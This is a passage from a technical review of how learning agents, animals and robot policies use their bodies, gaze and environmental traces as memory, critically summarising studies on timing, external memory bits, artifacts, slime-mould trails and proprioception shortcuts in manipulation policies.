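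The evidence about the recurrent agent is weaker in this respect, though its solution looks more like what a designer would expect. Deverett and colleagues summarised the activity of the agent's 128 LSTM units by their first principal component, the single pattern that accounts for most of the variation. This component rose steadily during the sample interval and fell after the Set cue, returning to its starting level after the same amount of time, much like a counter that counts up and then back down.

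But the agent's gaze also changed during the second half of the trial. It had stayed near the cross while the agent was measuring, then moved steadily towards the Go target to arrive at the right time. The network could get the remaining time from its counter, its gaze, or both. Only intervening on one of them could show which it used.

In one variation on the agents, Deverett and colleagues left the LSTM's weights at their random initial values and trained only the rest of the network. This agent learned the task equally well. The activity of a random recurrent network evidently changes over time in a way that other layers can learn to use. The springs in Johnson and colleagues' maze controllers similarly kept a trace of earlier input while they were still moving. Training may therefore have contributed less to the counter than its tidy shape suggests.

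In the other variation, the researchers computed the learning updates over stretches of 10 steps instead of 100. This made the feedforward agent much worse, but not the recurrent agent. A gaze path that is rewarded only at the end of the trial is presumably hard to learn when the algorithm can't connect a reward to movements made more than 10 steps earlier.

### A timing task in which actions change nothing

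An agent can keep time by moving its gaze only because its actions affect what it sees next. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that watched a video and had to mark every fourth frame. At each step it could choose "Go" or "Interval", and the next frame followed either way. Its actions could not affect its later observations, so it had to keep time inside the network.

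The agent, which contained an LSTM, learned the task. Its internal units oscillated, mostly with one peak every four frames, and the units that most influenced the "Interval" action had the largest oscillations. Agents trained to mark every second, third or fifth frame developed oscillations that matched those intervals. Pednekar and colleagues contrast these oscillations with the counter in Deverett and colleagues' agent. The two may differ because Pednekar's agent had to produce the same short interval each time, for which a repeating cycle is enough, whereas Deverett's agent had to measure a new interval on every trial.

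The oscillations reveal less than they seem to, because some units had to oscillate for the agent to succeed. An output that peaks every fourth frame has to come from internal activity with the same period. Pednekar and colleagues did not disable any of the units to test whether the timing would fail.

A test on a blank video provides more convincing evidence. The trained agent earned the maximum reward of 5 per episode even though every frame was identical, so it could only have used the network's internal state to time its actions. Its reward fell slightly on most ordinary videos, and to 4.35 on a sequence of random frames, which suggests that changing images slightly disrupted the agent's timing but were not the source of it.

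Yet the agents they trained on blank, constant or random frames from the beginning all failed to learn the task. Pednekar and colleagues conclude that the agent needs coherent visual input to develop its timing, even though it can later do without it. They seem to have trained only one agent on each kind of video, so the failures could also be due to chance. If their conclusion is right, testing a trained network without some input does not show whether it needed that input to learn.

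### Rats that keep time by moving

Deverett and colleagues compare their feedforward agent with the rats in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015). In a task of this kind, described in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, a rat gets water for pressing a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart. Over a month of training, each rat develops its own elaborate sequence of movements that fills the time between the presses and becomes more uniform.

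The rat could be using such a sequence of movements to keep time, or it could be performing them while an internal clock runs. To find out which, researchers have to disrupt the movements and measure whether the rat's timing changes.

Safaie, Jurado-Parras and colleagues (2019), in *The Embodied Nature of Well-Timed Behavior*, did this with a treadmill 90 cm long. When the belt started, it carried the rat backwards at 10 cm per second, away from a reward area at the front. The rat had to wait seven seconds before re-entering that area. If it entered too early, it had to run for an extra period, and if it entered late, it received a smaller drop of sugar solution.

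Most of the 54 rats waited in the reward area for the belt to start, stayed still until it had carried them to the back wall, and then ran to the front. The ride took up to seven or eight seconds, so a rat that ran on reaching the wall arrived at about the right time without having to estimate any duration. The 14 rats that did not develop this routine were less accurate and more variable than the others.

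Safaie and colleagues then changed the conditions for rats that had mastered the task. For 14 of them, the belt moved at a random speed between 5 and 30 cm per second in each trial. At the highest speed, the belt carries a rat to the back within three seconds, and a rat that then runs forward is much too early. The rats apparently continued with their routine, and every measure of performance dropped. In another test, the researchers removed the 1.5-second grace period that had let seven rats start in the reward area. These rats followed exactly the same trajectory as before and incurred penalties.

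These tests show that trained rats relied on the routine, but not that they could do nothing else. Safaie and colleagues so trained new rats in conditions where the routine did not work. Rats that experienced varying belt speeds from the beginning never waited as long as the original group, and their timing was best at 11.5 cm per second, a speed that suits the routine. When the required wait was only 3.5 seconds, rats' timing varied more relative to the interval. Three of the seven rats in this group ran to the back wall and returned, and their timing varied less than that of the four that tried to judge the moment from the middle of the belt. Doubling the belt speed for another group made the ride match the shorter wait, and their timing improved.

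Rats did poorly on a treadmill that never moved. Those that learned something ran to the back, made some movements there, then rushed to the front. Six rats from this version then switched to the moving belt and took as long to learn as beginners. Safaie and colleagues take this as a sign that the rats had learned a sequence of movements and nothing about the seven-second duration. That seems a little too strong, since a rat that knew the duration would still have had to learn to handle a moving floor.

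### Internal clocks in animals

In other timing tasks, movement seems to matter less. Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2014), in *Ongoing behavior predicts perceptual report of interval duration*, trained three rats and a mouse to judge whether the interval between two tones was longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds. The rats' head movements often predicted how they would judge an interval close to the boundary, in some cases from before the first tone. Head position before the interval cannot reflect its length, so part of the correlation must reflect a bias towards one answer. Adding head movements to a statistical model based on the rat's identity and the interval's length also improved its predictions only slightly, from 83.8% of choices to 84.5%. One of the rats barely moved its head during the interval, although it may have made vertical movements that the overhead camera could not detect.

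Neuroscience News' *Warping Time* describes an experiment with the same 1.5-second boundary in which researchers changed the temperature of the striatum, a brain region involved in controlling movement. Warming it made rats more likely to judge an interval as long, and cooling it made them more likely to judge it as short. According to Paton, who also worked on the study of head movements, the rats' movements did not speed up or slow down to match. This is hard to explain if the rats use their movements to measure time.

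In *Bidirectional Cerebellar Control of Suprasecond Timing in Rats*, rats had to hold their heads still in a port during tones of 2.5 or 3.5 seconds, which left little room for a routine like the one on the treadmill. However, the researchers did not measure very small movements such as whisking. In *Pause and Rewind*, Inagaki (2025) describes an internal timer for movements, made up of two linked brain regions, and compares it to an hourglass. According to a summary by Colgan of the Max Planck Institute, silencing the motor cortex pauses this timer and silencing the striatum resets it.

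*A behavioral integration mechanism underlies action timing* (Strassmann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether movements during a wait contribute to timing. The researchers used light to stimulate several different groups of neurons in mice, which changed how much the mice moved while waiting. Both increases and decreases in movement shifted the animals' timing, and there was a consistent quantitative relationship between the change in movement and the shift in timing. Stimulation could in theory alter an internal clock and the movements separately, but this is less likely because the effects of stimulating such different cell groups fit the same relationship.

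These results most plausibly mean that animals have internal timing signals but also use their movements to keep time. They seem to rely heavily on movement when their surroundings provide a better measure of time than an internal estimate, such as a wall they reach after seven seconds. The recurrent robots in the double T-maze behaved similarly, steering mostly by their position even though they had an internal memory.

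### Eye movements as a second memory

Primates seem to use their eyes in this way to remember a place. In *Tracking the Mind's Eye* (Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues, 2020), subjects steered through a virtual environment towards a goal they could no longer see. Those whose gaze followed the hidden goal more closely also navigated better, and humans became less precise when they had to keep their eyes still.

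Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Embodied Memory Through Gaze Control*, trained macaques and a recurrent network on a task of this type. A target flashed briefly on the ground, and the subject had to steer to its location with a joystick. There were no stable landmarks, but the subject could use the moving texture of the ground to work out how far it had travelled. The network could move its simulated eye freely and received the eye's position as an input. It was rewarded only for stopping near the target, not for looking anywhere in particular.

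Both the macaques and the network nevertheless kept their gaze on the place where the target had been, adjusting it as they moved. During a trial, their gaze drifted away from the target's true location. It matched where the subject eventually stopped more closely than where the target was, as expected if gaze reflects where the subject believes the target is.

To test whether storing information in gaze helps, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki added noise to the network's internal state, which made its internal memory less reliable. They trained agents with either a movable or a fixed eye at various noise levels. At high levels, only the agents with a movable eye still performed well. Gaze position is outside the noisy part of the network, so an agent can store its estimate in its gaze and read it back at the next step.

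They also ran the experiment missing from Deverett and colleagues' paper. When they pushed the agent's gaze up to 75 degrees to the left or right, the agent missed the target in the same direction, and larger pushes caused larger misses. The agent had been steering by where it was looking, even though it also had an internal memory.

This intervention was done only on the artificial agent. The evidence for the macaques comes from gaze recordings and from neurons in the posterior parietal cortex. The activity of these neurons, like that of the network's units, predicted the stopping point better than it predicted the true target. The fixation experiment with humans comes closer to a causal test in primates, but holding the eyes still also changes the view of the ground and takes some effort, either of which could make steering less precise.

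## Traces in the environment as memory

An agent that keeps a cue in its posture or gaze risks losing the cue whenever it has to move for another reason, whereas a mark in the surroundings stays where it is. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling mention tying a string around a finger and putting a book by the door to remember to take it to work. Both change what a person will see later, so that reacting to it is enough. Peshkin and colleagues call this stigmergy, a term that fits such marks better than it fits the moving gaze of Deverett and colleagues' agent.

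### A single external bit

Peshkin and colleagues gave a memoryless learning agent an external memory made of bits. The agent had extra actions that set a bit to 1 or cleared it to 0, and its next observation included the result.

One of their test problems illustrates the use of a single bit of memory. A cart runs on a track with an unloading point at the left end, a loading point at the right end and one stop in between. It starts empty at the unloading point and earns a reward for fetching a load and bringing it back. The cart cannot sense whether it is loaded.

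At the middle stop, an empty cart should go right and a loaded cart should go left, but the two situations look the same. A memoryless policy that always goes right there shuttles between the middle and the loading point forever, and one that always goes left never reaches the loading point. A memoryless policy does best by choosing at random. If it goes right with probability p, it needs 2/p moves on average to reach the loading point and 2/(1 − p) to get back. The total is lowest at p = 1/2, where a round trip averages eight moves, twice as many as necessary.

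With one external bit, the following rules complete every trip in four moves:

| What the cart observes | Bit | New value of the bit | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading point | 0 or 1 | 1 | Right |
| Middle stop | 1 | 1 | Right |
| Loading point | 0 or 1 | 0 | Left |
| Middle stop | 0 | 0 | Left |

The bit is 1 while the cart is empty and 0 while it is loaded, so the observation at the middle stop now contains the missing bit of information. The policy still only reacts, but together with the bit it forms a machine with two internal states, like those Kim evolved for the T-maze.

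The trip takes four moves only if the cart can change the bit while moving. In the experiments, changing it took a separate step. Both learning algorithms that Peshkin and colleagues tried solved the three-stop problem easily. On a track with five stops, most runs settled on the shortest possible trip of nine steps. The researchers then added another loading point, where picking up a load led to a punishment, and only one of the algorithms still learned reliably. The other penalized every action on a failed trip equally, including the good ones.

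Toro Icarte and colleagues later gave a general definition of such memories. An external memory consists of a set of possible contents, a set of writing actions, a rule for updating the contents and a starting value. At each step, the policy observes the world and the memory, and chooses one action for each. The best memoryless policy with such a memory is never worse than the best one without it, because a policy can ignore the memory. If the memory is large enough, the best memoryless policy is as good as the best policy that uses the whole history.

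Learning to use the memory is harder, because a freely writable bit can hold a false record. In the grid world with the cookie, the bit should show whether the agent has switched off the force that drags it down. But the agent can write "off" without pressing the button. Observations that include "off" have a high estimated value, because they have often led quickly to the cookie. An algorithm that judges an action by the value of the next observation will therefore favour writing "off" too early.

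Toro Icarte and colleagues' remedy was an engineered memory that can hold only observations the agent has made. The policy decides whether to save the current observation but cannot alter it. With this memory, a standard learning algorithm solved navigation tasks in which the same algorithm with an LSTM did no better than random. Restricting what the agent could write to the memory made it more useful.

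### Observations that guarantee earlier ones

Ordinary surroundings keep traces of the past, even though they have no memory bits. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an observation o as an artifact of a different observation o′ if, whenever the agent observes o, it must have observed o′ earlier. Their example is a reader, Alice, who folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she sees the folded page, she must have seen the same page unfolded before.

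Their main theorem says that an agent can drop an observation from its history if it has an artifact of that observation. Let H be a history that contains both o′ and its artifact o, let H′ be the same history without o′, and let x be the next observation. By the standard rule for splitting up mutual information,

I(x; H) = I(x; H′) + I(x; o′ | H′).

The last term is the information that o′ adds about the future when H′ is already known. H′ still contains o, which guarantees o′, so the term is zero and the shorter history predicts the next observation just as well. A history with several artifacts can lose one observation per artifact, provided the artifacts guarantee different observations.

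The proof assumes that o′ occurred a fixed number of steps before o, which the definition does not guarantee. A folded corner shows that Alice saw the page unfolded at some point, but not when. If the delay varies, the artifact does not determine what she saw at any particular step, and the last term need not be zero. Martin (2026) revised the definition in a later talk, also titled *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, adding a condition on the steps between the two observations.

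Martin and colleagues measure how much memory an environment supplies by comparing it with a copy without the artifacts. An agent externalises memory if no agent of the same design with equal or smaller capacity can perform as well in the copy as it does in the original. Capacity means the number of weights the agent can learn. If an agent needs C weights with the artifacts and C′ weights without them to perform equally well, C′ − C is an upper bound on the memory it has externalised.

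### The grid experiments

Each agent had to find a goal in a grid of 13 × 13 cells. Each cell had its own faint pattern of 8 × 8 black and white pixels, and the agent saw the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, an image of 24 × 24 pixels. It could not see walls, the goal or a marker of its own position. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and then went back to the start.

The simpler agents used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels. Martin and colleagues limited these agents' capacity by cropping the image around the agent. The smallest agent received 4 × 4 pixels and had 16 weights per action, and the largest received the whole image and had 576. The other agents, called DQNs, were feedforward networks with two or three layers and between 4 and 32 units per hidden layer. All the agents chose actions based on the current observation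 alone.

Martin and colleagues trained 30 copies of each agent from different random starting weights. They counted memory as externalised if an agent with a visible artifact did significantly better than a larger agent without one. The table gives the linear agents' average total reward, which is the average number of times they reached the goal.

| What was visible in the grid | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
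|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps longer than the shortest | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
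| The agent's own fading path | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path visible, an agent with 16 weights per action earned more than three times as much as an agent with 64 weights per action and no path. By the definition, the smaller agent had externalised up to 48 weights' worth of memory per action. The effect was smaller in the DQNs. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer earned 4,313 with the shortest path and 3,658 without it. A network with 32 units per layer earned 4,179 without the path.

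The other paths and the landmarks (shapes such as circles and triangles) also let some linear agents outperform larger agents that lacked them. Martin and colleagues point out that the agents cannot simply have been following paths, since a random path does not lead to the goal and the landmarks are not paths.

The table suggests the markings helped in two ways. With 16 weights, only the shortest path made a large difference, presumably because it showed the agent where to go. With 576 weights, the misleading path was as useful as the shortest one. Any distinctive marking makes cells easier to tell apart, and an agent with enough weights can learn what to do at each one.

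### Whether a drawn path is a memory

The experimenters drew the fixed paths and landmarks, and the agent could not change them. A fixed path therefore contains information about the route to the goal but no record of the agent's past. It could just be a more informative observation, like a better road sign.

The definition of an artifact does not distinguish the grid with a path from the grid without one. Every episode begins in the same cell, so the view from any other cell guarantees that the agent has seen the view from the starting cell. Read literally, the definition is therefore met even without a path. Drawing a path guarantees little more about what the agent has seen, because an agent that sees part of the path may have come from the side and never seen the rest.

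In the T-maze, the correct turn depends on a past event, but in the grid the best move depends only on the current cell, which the full image identifies. An agent with enough weights therefore needs no record of the past in the grid, with or without a path. The path reduces the capacity the agent needs, because it no longer has to learn a rule for each place. Martin and colleagues call this capacity procedural memory, the kind involved in habits. Martin said in a talk, "When we say memory, we mean capacity."

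The smallest agents are a partial exception, because cropping hides information from them. About 10% of the background pixels are black. If the pixels are independent, a patch of 4 × 4 pixels is completely white with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19, so the smallest agent could not tell about 31 of the 169 cells apart. A path across some of those cells would give the agent something to react to, but it would still be information about where the agent is now.

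Martin's talk sets out the argument for calling this external memory. It assumes that achieving a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or the environment. If an agent achieves the same goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have supplied the difference. The assumption of a fixed amount is the weak point, because a visible path changes the function that the agent has to learn and may simply make it easier. Arrows painted on every cell would reduce the required capacity even further, but few people would call them the agent's memory.

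Martin and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They assess their artifacts against three criteria for external memory: it must improve decisions, be open to change, and involve some process that selects what is relevant. The criteria come from Sims and Kiverstein's *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind* (2021) and from earlier work in philosophy. Fixed paths fail the second criterion, but Martin and colleagues reply that these paths still produce the effect. To them, this suggests that reading the environment matters more than writing to it when an agent learns to navigate, and that the criteria may need refining. One could equally conclude that the effect is not specific to memory.

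The earlier philosophical work does not support their conclusion either. In *Is external memory memory?*, Michaelian (2012) argues that it is not, because human memory reshapes its contents as it stores and retrieves them, whereas a notebook is meant to preserve what someone wrote. For this reason, Michaelian rejects as inadequate a list of criteria that a notebook would meet. This argument concerns whether the two belong to the same natural kind. A trace can still carry information about an agent's past and guide its behaviour, whether or not we call it memory.

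### Trails that agents leave themselves

A trail the agent leaves is a better candidate for memory, because what the agent sees later depends on what it did earlier. In their last experiment, Martin and colleagues had the agent leave a noisy line that faded behind it as it moved. With their settings, a marked pixel lasted about 140 steps on average. According to Martin's talk, the trail gradually came to show the route the agent took most often, and this route improved with training.

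The agent left the trail automatically, so it did not have to learn to record its path. The trail could appear only where the agent had been, so it could not be a false record. But it did not show which way the agent had been going.

The experiment that best fits the idea of memory provides the weakest evidence for it, because the effect was significant at only one capacity. Agents with 256 weights and their own trail earned 7,599, against 6,434 for agents with 400 weights and no trail. That difference is larger because, without a trail, agents with 400 weights unexpectedly did worse than agents with 256. Among agents with 256 weights, the average was 7,599 with the trail and 6,842 without it, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. Average reward was higher with the trail at every capacity, so a small benefit is plausible. Martin's slides describe the definition as "approximately satisfied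 in a few cases".

An older simulation, in which agents had to take time to make marks, produced a much larger effect. In Chandrasekharan and Stewart (2004), *Reactive Agents Learn to Add Epistemic Structures to the World*, ten agents travelled back and forth between a home and a target on a 30 × 30 grid. Instead of moving, an agent could make its current square more "home-like" or more "target-like". It could also move towards the most home-like or most target-like neighbouring square. The marks spread and faded. The learning algorithm penalised every step until the agent had returned home, so making a mark brought no immediate benefit.

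The agents nevertheless learned to spend 58% of their time making marks. By the end they needed about 150 steps for a round trip, compared with about 300 for agents that could not make marks.

These agents had some internal memory. One bit recorded whether the agent had already reached the target, which determined which of the two places it should look for next, and a small counter recorded how long ago it had last made a mark. Learning brought no significant improvement if the researchers removed any of the agents' sensors, including the bit and the counter. The marks helped the agents find the two places, and because all ten agents shared the grid, each could benefit from marks that others had made.

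The best direct evidence that an organism relies on its own trail comes from a slime mould, a single-celled organism without a brain that leaves a layer of slime behind as it moves. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments* (Reid, Latty and colleagues, 2012), 39 of 40 slime moulds chose a clean path over one covered in slime. The researchers then placed a U-shaped barrier between the slime mould and some sugar. An organism that only follows the scent of sugar gets stuck behind the barrier, but one that avoids places it has already visited will eventually find its way round.

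On a clean surface, 96% of the slime moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours. When Reid and colleagues first coated the whole surface with slime, which hid the organism's own trail, only 33% did. The coating made no detectable difference when there was no barrier, so it had not simply slowed the organisms down or masked the sugar. Martin and colleagues compared agents trained with and without a trail, but they did not report the equivalent test, which would have been to hide or move the trail of an agent that had already learned to use one.

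### Markers against internal memory

Reid and colleagues suggest that memory in the environment came before memory in the nervous system. Mahato, Kaliyur and colleagues, in *Use of External Markers by Reactive Agents as an Easier Evolutionary Route*, tested part of this idea by evolving simulated agents to catch two falling balls. One ball falls faster than the other. By the time the agent catches it, the slower ball is out of sensor range, so the agent has to move towards a ball it cannot detect.

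At that moment the agent's position would indicate where the other ball is, since an agent that has just caught the left ball needs to go right, but the agent cannot sense its position. When no ball is in range, a memoryless agent can only repeat one action, like the memoryless networks in Miglino and colleagues' detour experiments. A trail of markers gives it something to react to. Many of the evolved agents dropped markers in one pattern when the left ball was faster and in another when the right ball was faster.

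Mahato and colleagues compared these marker-droppers with recurrent networks and with feedforward networks that also received earlier sensor readings. Their evolutionary algorithm could add and remove connections as well as change weights. They ran it 150 times for each type, with at most 100 generations per run.

| Type of network | Runs that produced an agent catching every ball | Average generation of first success |
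|---|---|---|
| Memoryless with markers | 100% | 11 |
| Feedforward with delayed inputs | 61–77%, depending on the number of delays | 47–53 |
| Recurrent | 36% | 59 |

The marker-droppers also coped best when the researchers changed the speed of the balls after evolution.

The marker-droppers had an important advantage in this comparison because they could influence their own later input from the first generation. They started with two working marker sensors, an output for dropping markers, and connections from every sensor to every output. The recurrent networks started without any recurrent connections, and the delayed inputs started switched off, so evolution had to add those links before it could improve them. Mahato and colleagues argue that this advantage is realistic, because an animal could reuse existing senses and excretions as markers. The results support the claim that external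 memory evolves quickly in an animal that already has these abilities, but not that using markers is inherently easier than using recurrence.

The task also suits markers because the agent has to remember a place. Mahato and colleagues expect that a single type of marker would work less well for remembering a sequence, and that agents sharing a space would need to tell their own markers from those of others.

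In preliminary runs where networks could evolve to use both markers and recurrent connections, the successful ones relied heavily on markers and had at most one recurrent loop. The networks that dropped markers already caught every ball, so adding internal memory offered no advantage. Carvalho and Nolfi's robots, by contrast, developed internal memory after first learning to remember by position, which had left them with mistakes to correct.

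## Robot and driving policies that read their own state instead of the scene

A robot can use the state of its body as a substitute for perception as well as for memory. The arm that Zhang and colleagues trained may have kept a record of a cue in its joint angles after the cue disappeared. In the cases below, the object or road stays in view of the cameras, but the policy still chooses its action largely from readings of its own joints or speed.

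### Why joint readings predict a demonstrated action

In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and a network learns to reproduce their actions. Each training example pairs an observation o (camera images and usually the proprioceptive state) with the action a that the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise

L = −Σ log π(a | o),

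which is small when the policy gives the demonstrated actions a high probability. L does not depend on whether the robot would complete the task, or on which part of o the policy uses.

Joint readings alone predict much of the action a. Arms move smoothly, so the next movement tends to continue the last one. Demonstrations of the same task also follow similar routes. If a cup always stands in about the same place, the position of the gripper shows how far the task has progressed and what comes next. The joint readings give this position exactly in a few numbers, whereas a network has to learn to find the cup among thousands of pixels.

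Suppose a two-armed robot has to pick up an apple with the nearer hand. In every demonstration with the apple on the left, the robot starts with its arms raised. In every demonstration with the apple on the right, it starts with them lowered. The starting pose then carries the full bit of information about the apple's side, and I(side; image | pose) is zero, so the camera adds nothing. A policy that reads only the pose fits the choice of hand perfectly. New demonstrations collected in the same way would not expose it, but separating pose and side does:

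| Starting pose | Apple | Hand chosen from the pose | Hand chosen from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised (as in training) | Left | Left | Left |
| Lowered (as in training) | Right | Right | Right |
| Raised | Right | Left (wrong) | Right |
| Lowered | Left | Right (wrong) | Left |

If all four combinations are equally common, the policy that reads the pose is correct half the time.

A small model suggests which solution training will favour. Let s be the side that the pose indicates and v the side that the image shows, each −1 for left and +1 for right. The policy chooses the right hand with log-odds

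z = w_s·k·s + w_v·v,

where k says how much stronger the pose signal is than the visual signal when training begins. In the demonstrations s always equals v, so the loss depends only on the sum k·w_s + w_v. Gradient descent starting from zero raises w_s k times as fast as w_v, and the pose's contribution to z, which is k·w_s, ends up k² times as large as the image's. With k = 2 the pose outweighs the image four to one, and the robot follows the pose whenever the two disagree. A few demonstrations that break the pairing would favour the image, but only weakly. If they made up 1% of the data, the pose would still predict the correct hand 99% of the time.

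### A humanoid that chose its hand by its starting pose

Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to pick up an apple and put it on a plate. Its policy was a version of GR00T, a vision-language-action model, which turns images, a written instruction and the robot's state into movements. In their original 306 demonstrations, the robot started in one pose when the apple was on the left and another when it was on the right, though both poses occurred when the apple was in the centre. The trained policy tended to choose which hand to use based on the starting pose.

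They then collected 304 new demonstrations from eight starting poses, each paired equally often with left and right apples. Across six test poses, average success rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for a policy with only a high-mounted camera, and from 14.2% to 72.5% for one that also had wrist cameras. The amount of data had barely changed, so the gain came from its composition. But the new set both removed the link between starting pose and apple position and covered more poses, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

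Jung and Park tested nine policies trained on different mixtures of data, each from 17 starting poses with 20 trials per pose. At one pose, success ranged from 15% to 95% depending on the policy. To measure the choice of hand separately from success, they compared how strongly the policy moved each side early in a trial:

H = (A_R − A_L) / (A_R + A_L),

where A_R and A_L are the average sizes of the commanded movements on the right and left. Let μ_R be the average of H when the apple is on the right, and μ_L when it is on the left. Then (μ_R + μ_L)/2 measures a fixed preference for one hand, and (μ_R − μ_L)/2 measures how much the apple's side matters. The second quantity would be zero for a policy that read only the pose.

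From one starting pose, the robot often reached with its right hand even for an apple on the left. A similar pose did not have this effect, and the two differed mainly in two joints of the right arm. Jung and Park exchanged the values of those joints, and as a control exchanged two joints that differed less:

| Starting pose | Joints exchanged | Trials with a right-hand attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | 7 of 8 |
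| Biased | One of the two most different | 3 of 10 |
| Biased | Both of the most different | 0 of 4 |
| Biased | Two control joints | 9 of 9 |
| Unbiased | None | 0 of 12 |
| Unbiased | Both of the most different | 7 of 7 |
| Unbiased | Two control joints | 0 of 12 |

The samples are small, but the effect is large and occurs in both directions. In two other policies, a broader exchange of four joints removed a wrong-hand preference, but the reverse exchange had little or no effect.

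Moving a joint also changes the camera images. When Jung and Park masked the right wrist camera, right-hand attempts at apples on the left fell from 97.1% to 40.5%. Some of the pose's influence therefore seems to have reached the policy through the images, so deleting the joint readings might not have removed it.

The original pairing cannot directly explain this bias either, because the policy in the exchange experiment was trained on the eight-pose dataset, where the starting pose did not predict which side the apple was on. The biased pose was not one of those eight, so the network may have extrapolated badly to it.

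At another weak pose, the policy with only the high camera succeeded in 6 of 20 trials (30%). After Jung and Park added demonstrations from two poses on either side of it, the policy succeeded in 15 of 20 (75%). This remedy works only for weak poses that someone has already found.

### Removing the joint readings

A more drastic remedy is to train the policy without the robot's own state as input. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, did this with π0, another vision-language-action model. For three pick-and-place tasks, they deliberately kept the demonstrations narrow, with the table always 80 cm high and the objects within a small area. They then tested the robots with the table at 72 and 90 cm, and with the target moved sideways by 5 and 10 cm.

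Across their real-robot tasks, removing the state raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions. The results for putting a pen in a holder, with 30 trials per table height, help to explain why:

| Policy | 72 cm | 80 cm (training) | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With state | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| With state, readings shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
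| With state, random noise of up to 5 cm on the height reading | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Without state, normal wrist camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without state, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row is the most informative. When the researchers corrected the state for the change in table height, a policy that had failed every trial succeeded in all of them. The images and the physical task had not changed, so the height reading must have caused the failures.

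Removing the state helps only if the actions don't depend on absolute position either. Zhao and colleagues had the policy command small displacements of the gripper, such as "3 cm down". A policy that commands an absolute height will still aim for the height of the table it was trained on. Relative changes in joint angle also fail, because the same change moves the gripper differently depending on the arm's posture. All the alternatives to relative gripper movements succeeded every time in the training layout and never at new positions.

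The cameras also have to show everything relevant to the task. With only an overhead camera, the policy without state succeeded in 13% of trials at new horizontal positions. Adding two wide-angle wrist cameras raised this to 58%, and then removing the overhead camera raised it to 100%. Wrist cameras move with the gripper, so a pen at the right distance looks the same in their images on any table. An overhead camera shows where things are in the room, which apparently gave the policy another way to tie its movements to the training layout.

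Zhao and colleagues trained the policy with state on more varied demonstrations, collected at table heights from 75 to 84 cm in steps of 1 cm, but it still succeeded in only 12% of trials at new heights. Both test heights were outside that range, so these trials tested extrapolation. The policies without state, however, can need retraining when the background changes, and on a two-armed robot they sometimes move the idle arm unexpectedly.

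### What joint readings are good for

In Zhao and colleagues' familiar layouts, policies with and without state did about equally well. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, they averaged 93.8% with state and 94.5% without it. Other experiments suggest that some tasks need joint readings, although these results alone would suggest that the readings are dispensable.

In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found that simply adding joint readings to the images made policies worse. Success at threading a pin through a hole fell from 43.6% to 33.2%. To locate the problem, they had a vision-only policy perform an assembly task and gave the combined policy control for 10 time steps. The switch did little harm while the arm was continuing a movement. It did much more harm between movements, when the robot most needed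 vision to find its next target.

They argue that, as in the small model above, the joint readings quickly reduce the training error, which leaves little error to drive learning in the visual part of the network. Their method, GAP, therefore slows learning from joint readings around changes of movement. During the first half of training only, it multiplies each update to the part of the network that processes these readings by λ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the estimated probability that the movement is changing and λ is 0.3.

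With GAP, the policy succeeded at threading in 53.0% of trials, more than with vision alone. The visual part of the network had also improved. When Lu and colleagues froze it and trained a new output stage on its features alone, success on the assembly task rose from 61% to 74%, and from 45% to 69% with objects in new places. So the joint readings were useful for precise movement once they no longer kept the network from learning to use vision.

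Joint readings also helped in a task where the robot pushes an object to a point hidden behind a wall, and Lu and colleagues count this as a second case where vision is not enough. But the hidden point was in the same place in every trial, so a policy could memorize it and use the joint readings to reach it. The same shortcut failed when Zhao and colleagues moved the table. The threading result is better evidence for keeping the readings, because the objects' starting positions varied.

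In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a robot's state input conflict with its camera images by closing the gripper just before it reached a cup. The state then indicated a successful grasp, while the cameras showed the cup still on the table. The robot carried on to the destination without the cup in 46 of 50 trials. With the state input set to zero, it did so in 17 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33, but its success rate in normal trials fell from 70% to 40%.

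This drop looks like the strongest evidence that policies need their joint readings, but it may have another explanation. The researchers seem to have zeroed the joint readings of a policy trained with them, and a network can fail on inputs that were absent from its training. Zhao and colleagues trained their policies without state from the start of fine-tuning and saw no such drop. The remedy in *ReViP* keeps the joint readings and adds a second vision-language model that describes the current stage of the task, for instance that the object has fallen. This raised average success from 36% to 59% on eight simulated tasks with dropped, swapped or moved objects.

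A third option is to keep the readings but remove the part that identifies the starting position. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, worked with a shop robot that slides along two rails to set fallen bottles upright on shelves. They subtracted the robot's starting rail position from every later one:

s′(t) = s(t) − s(0).

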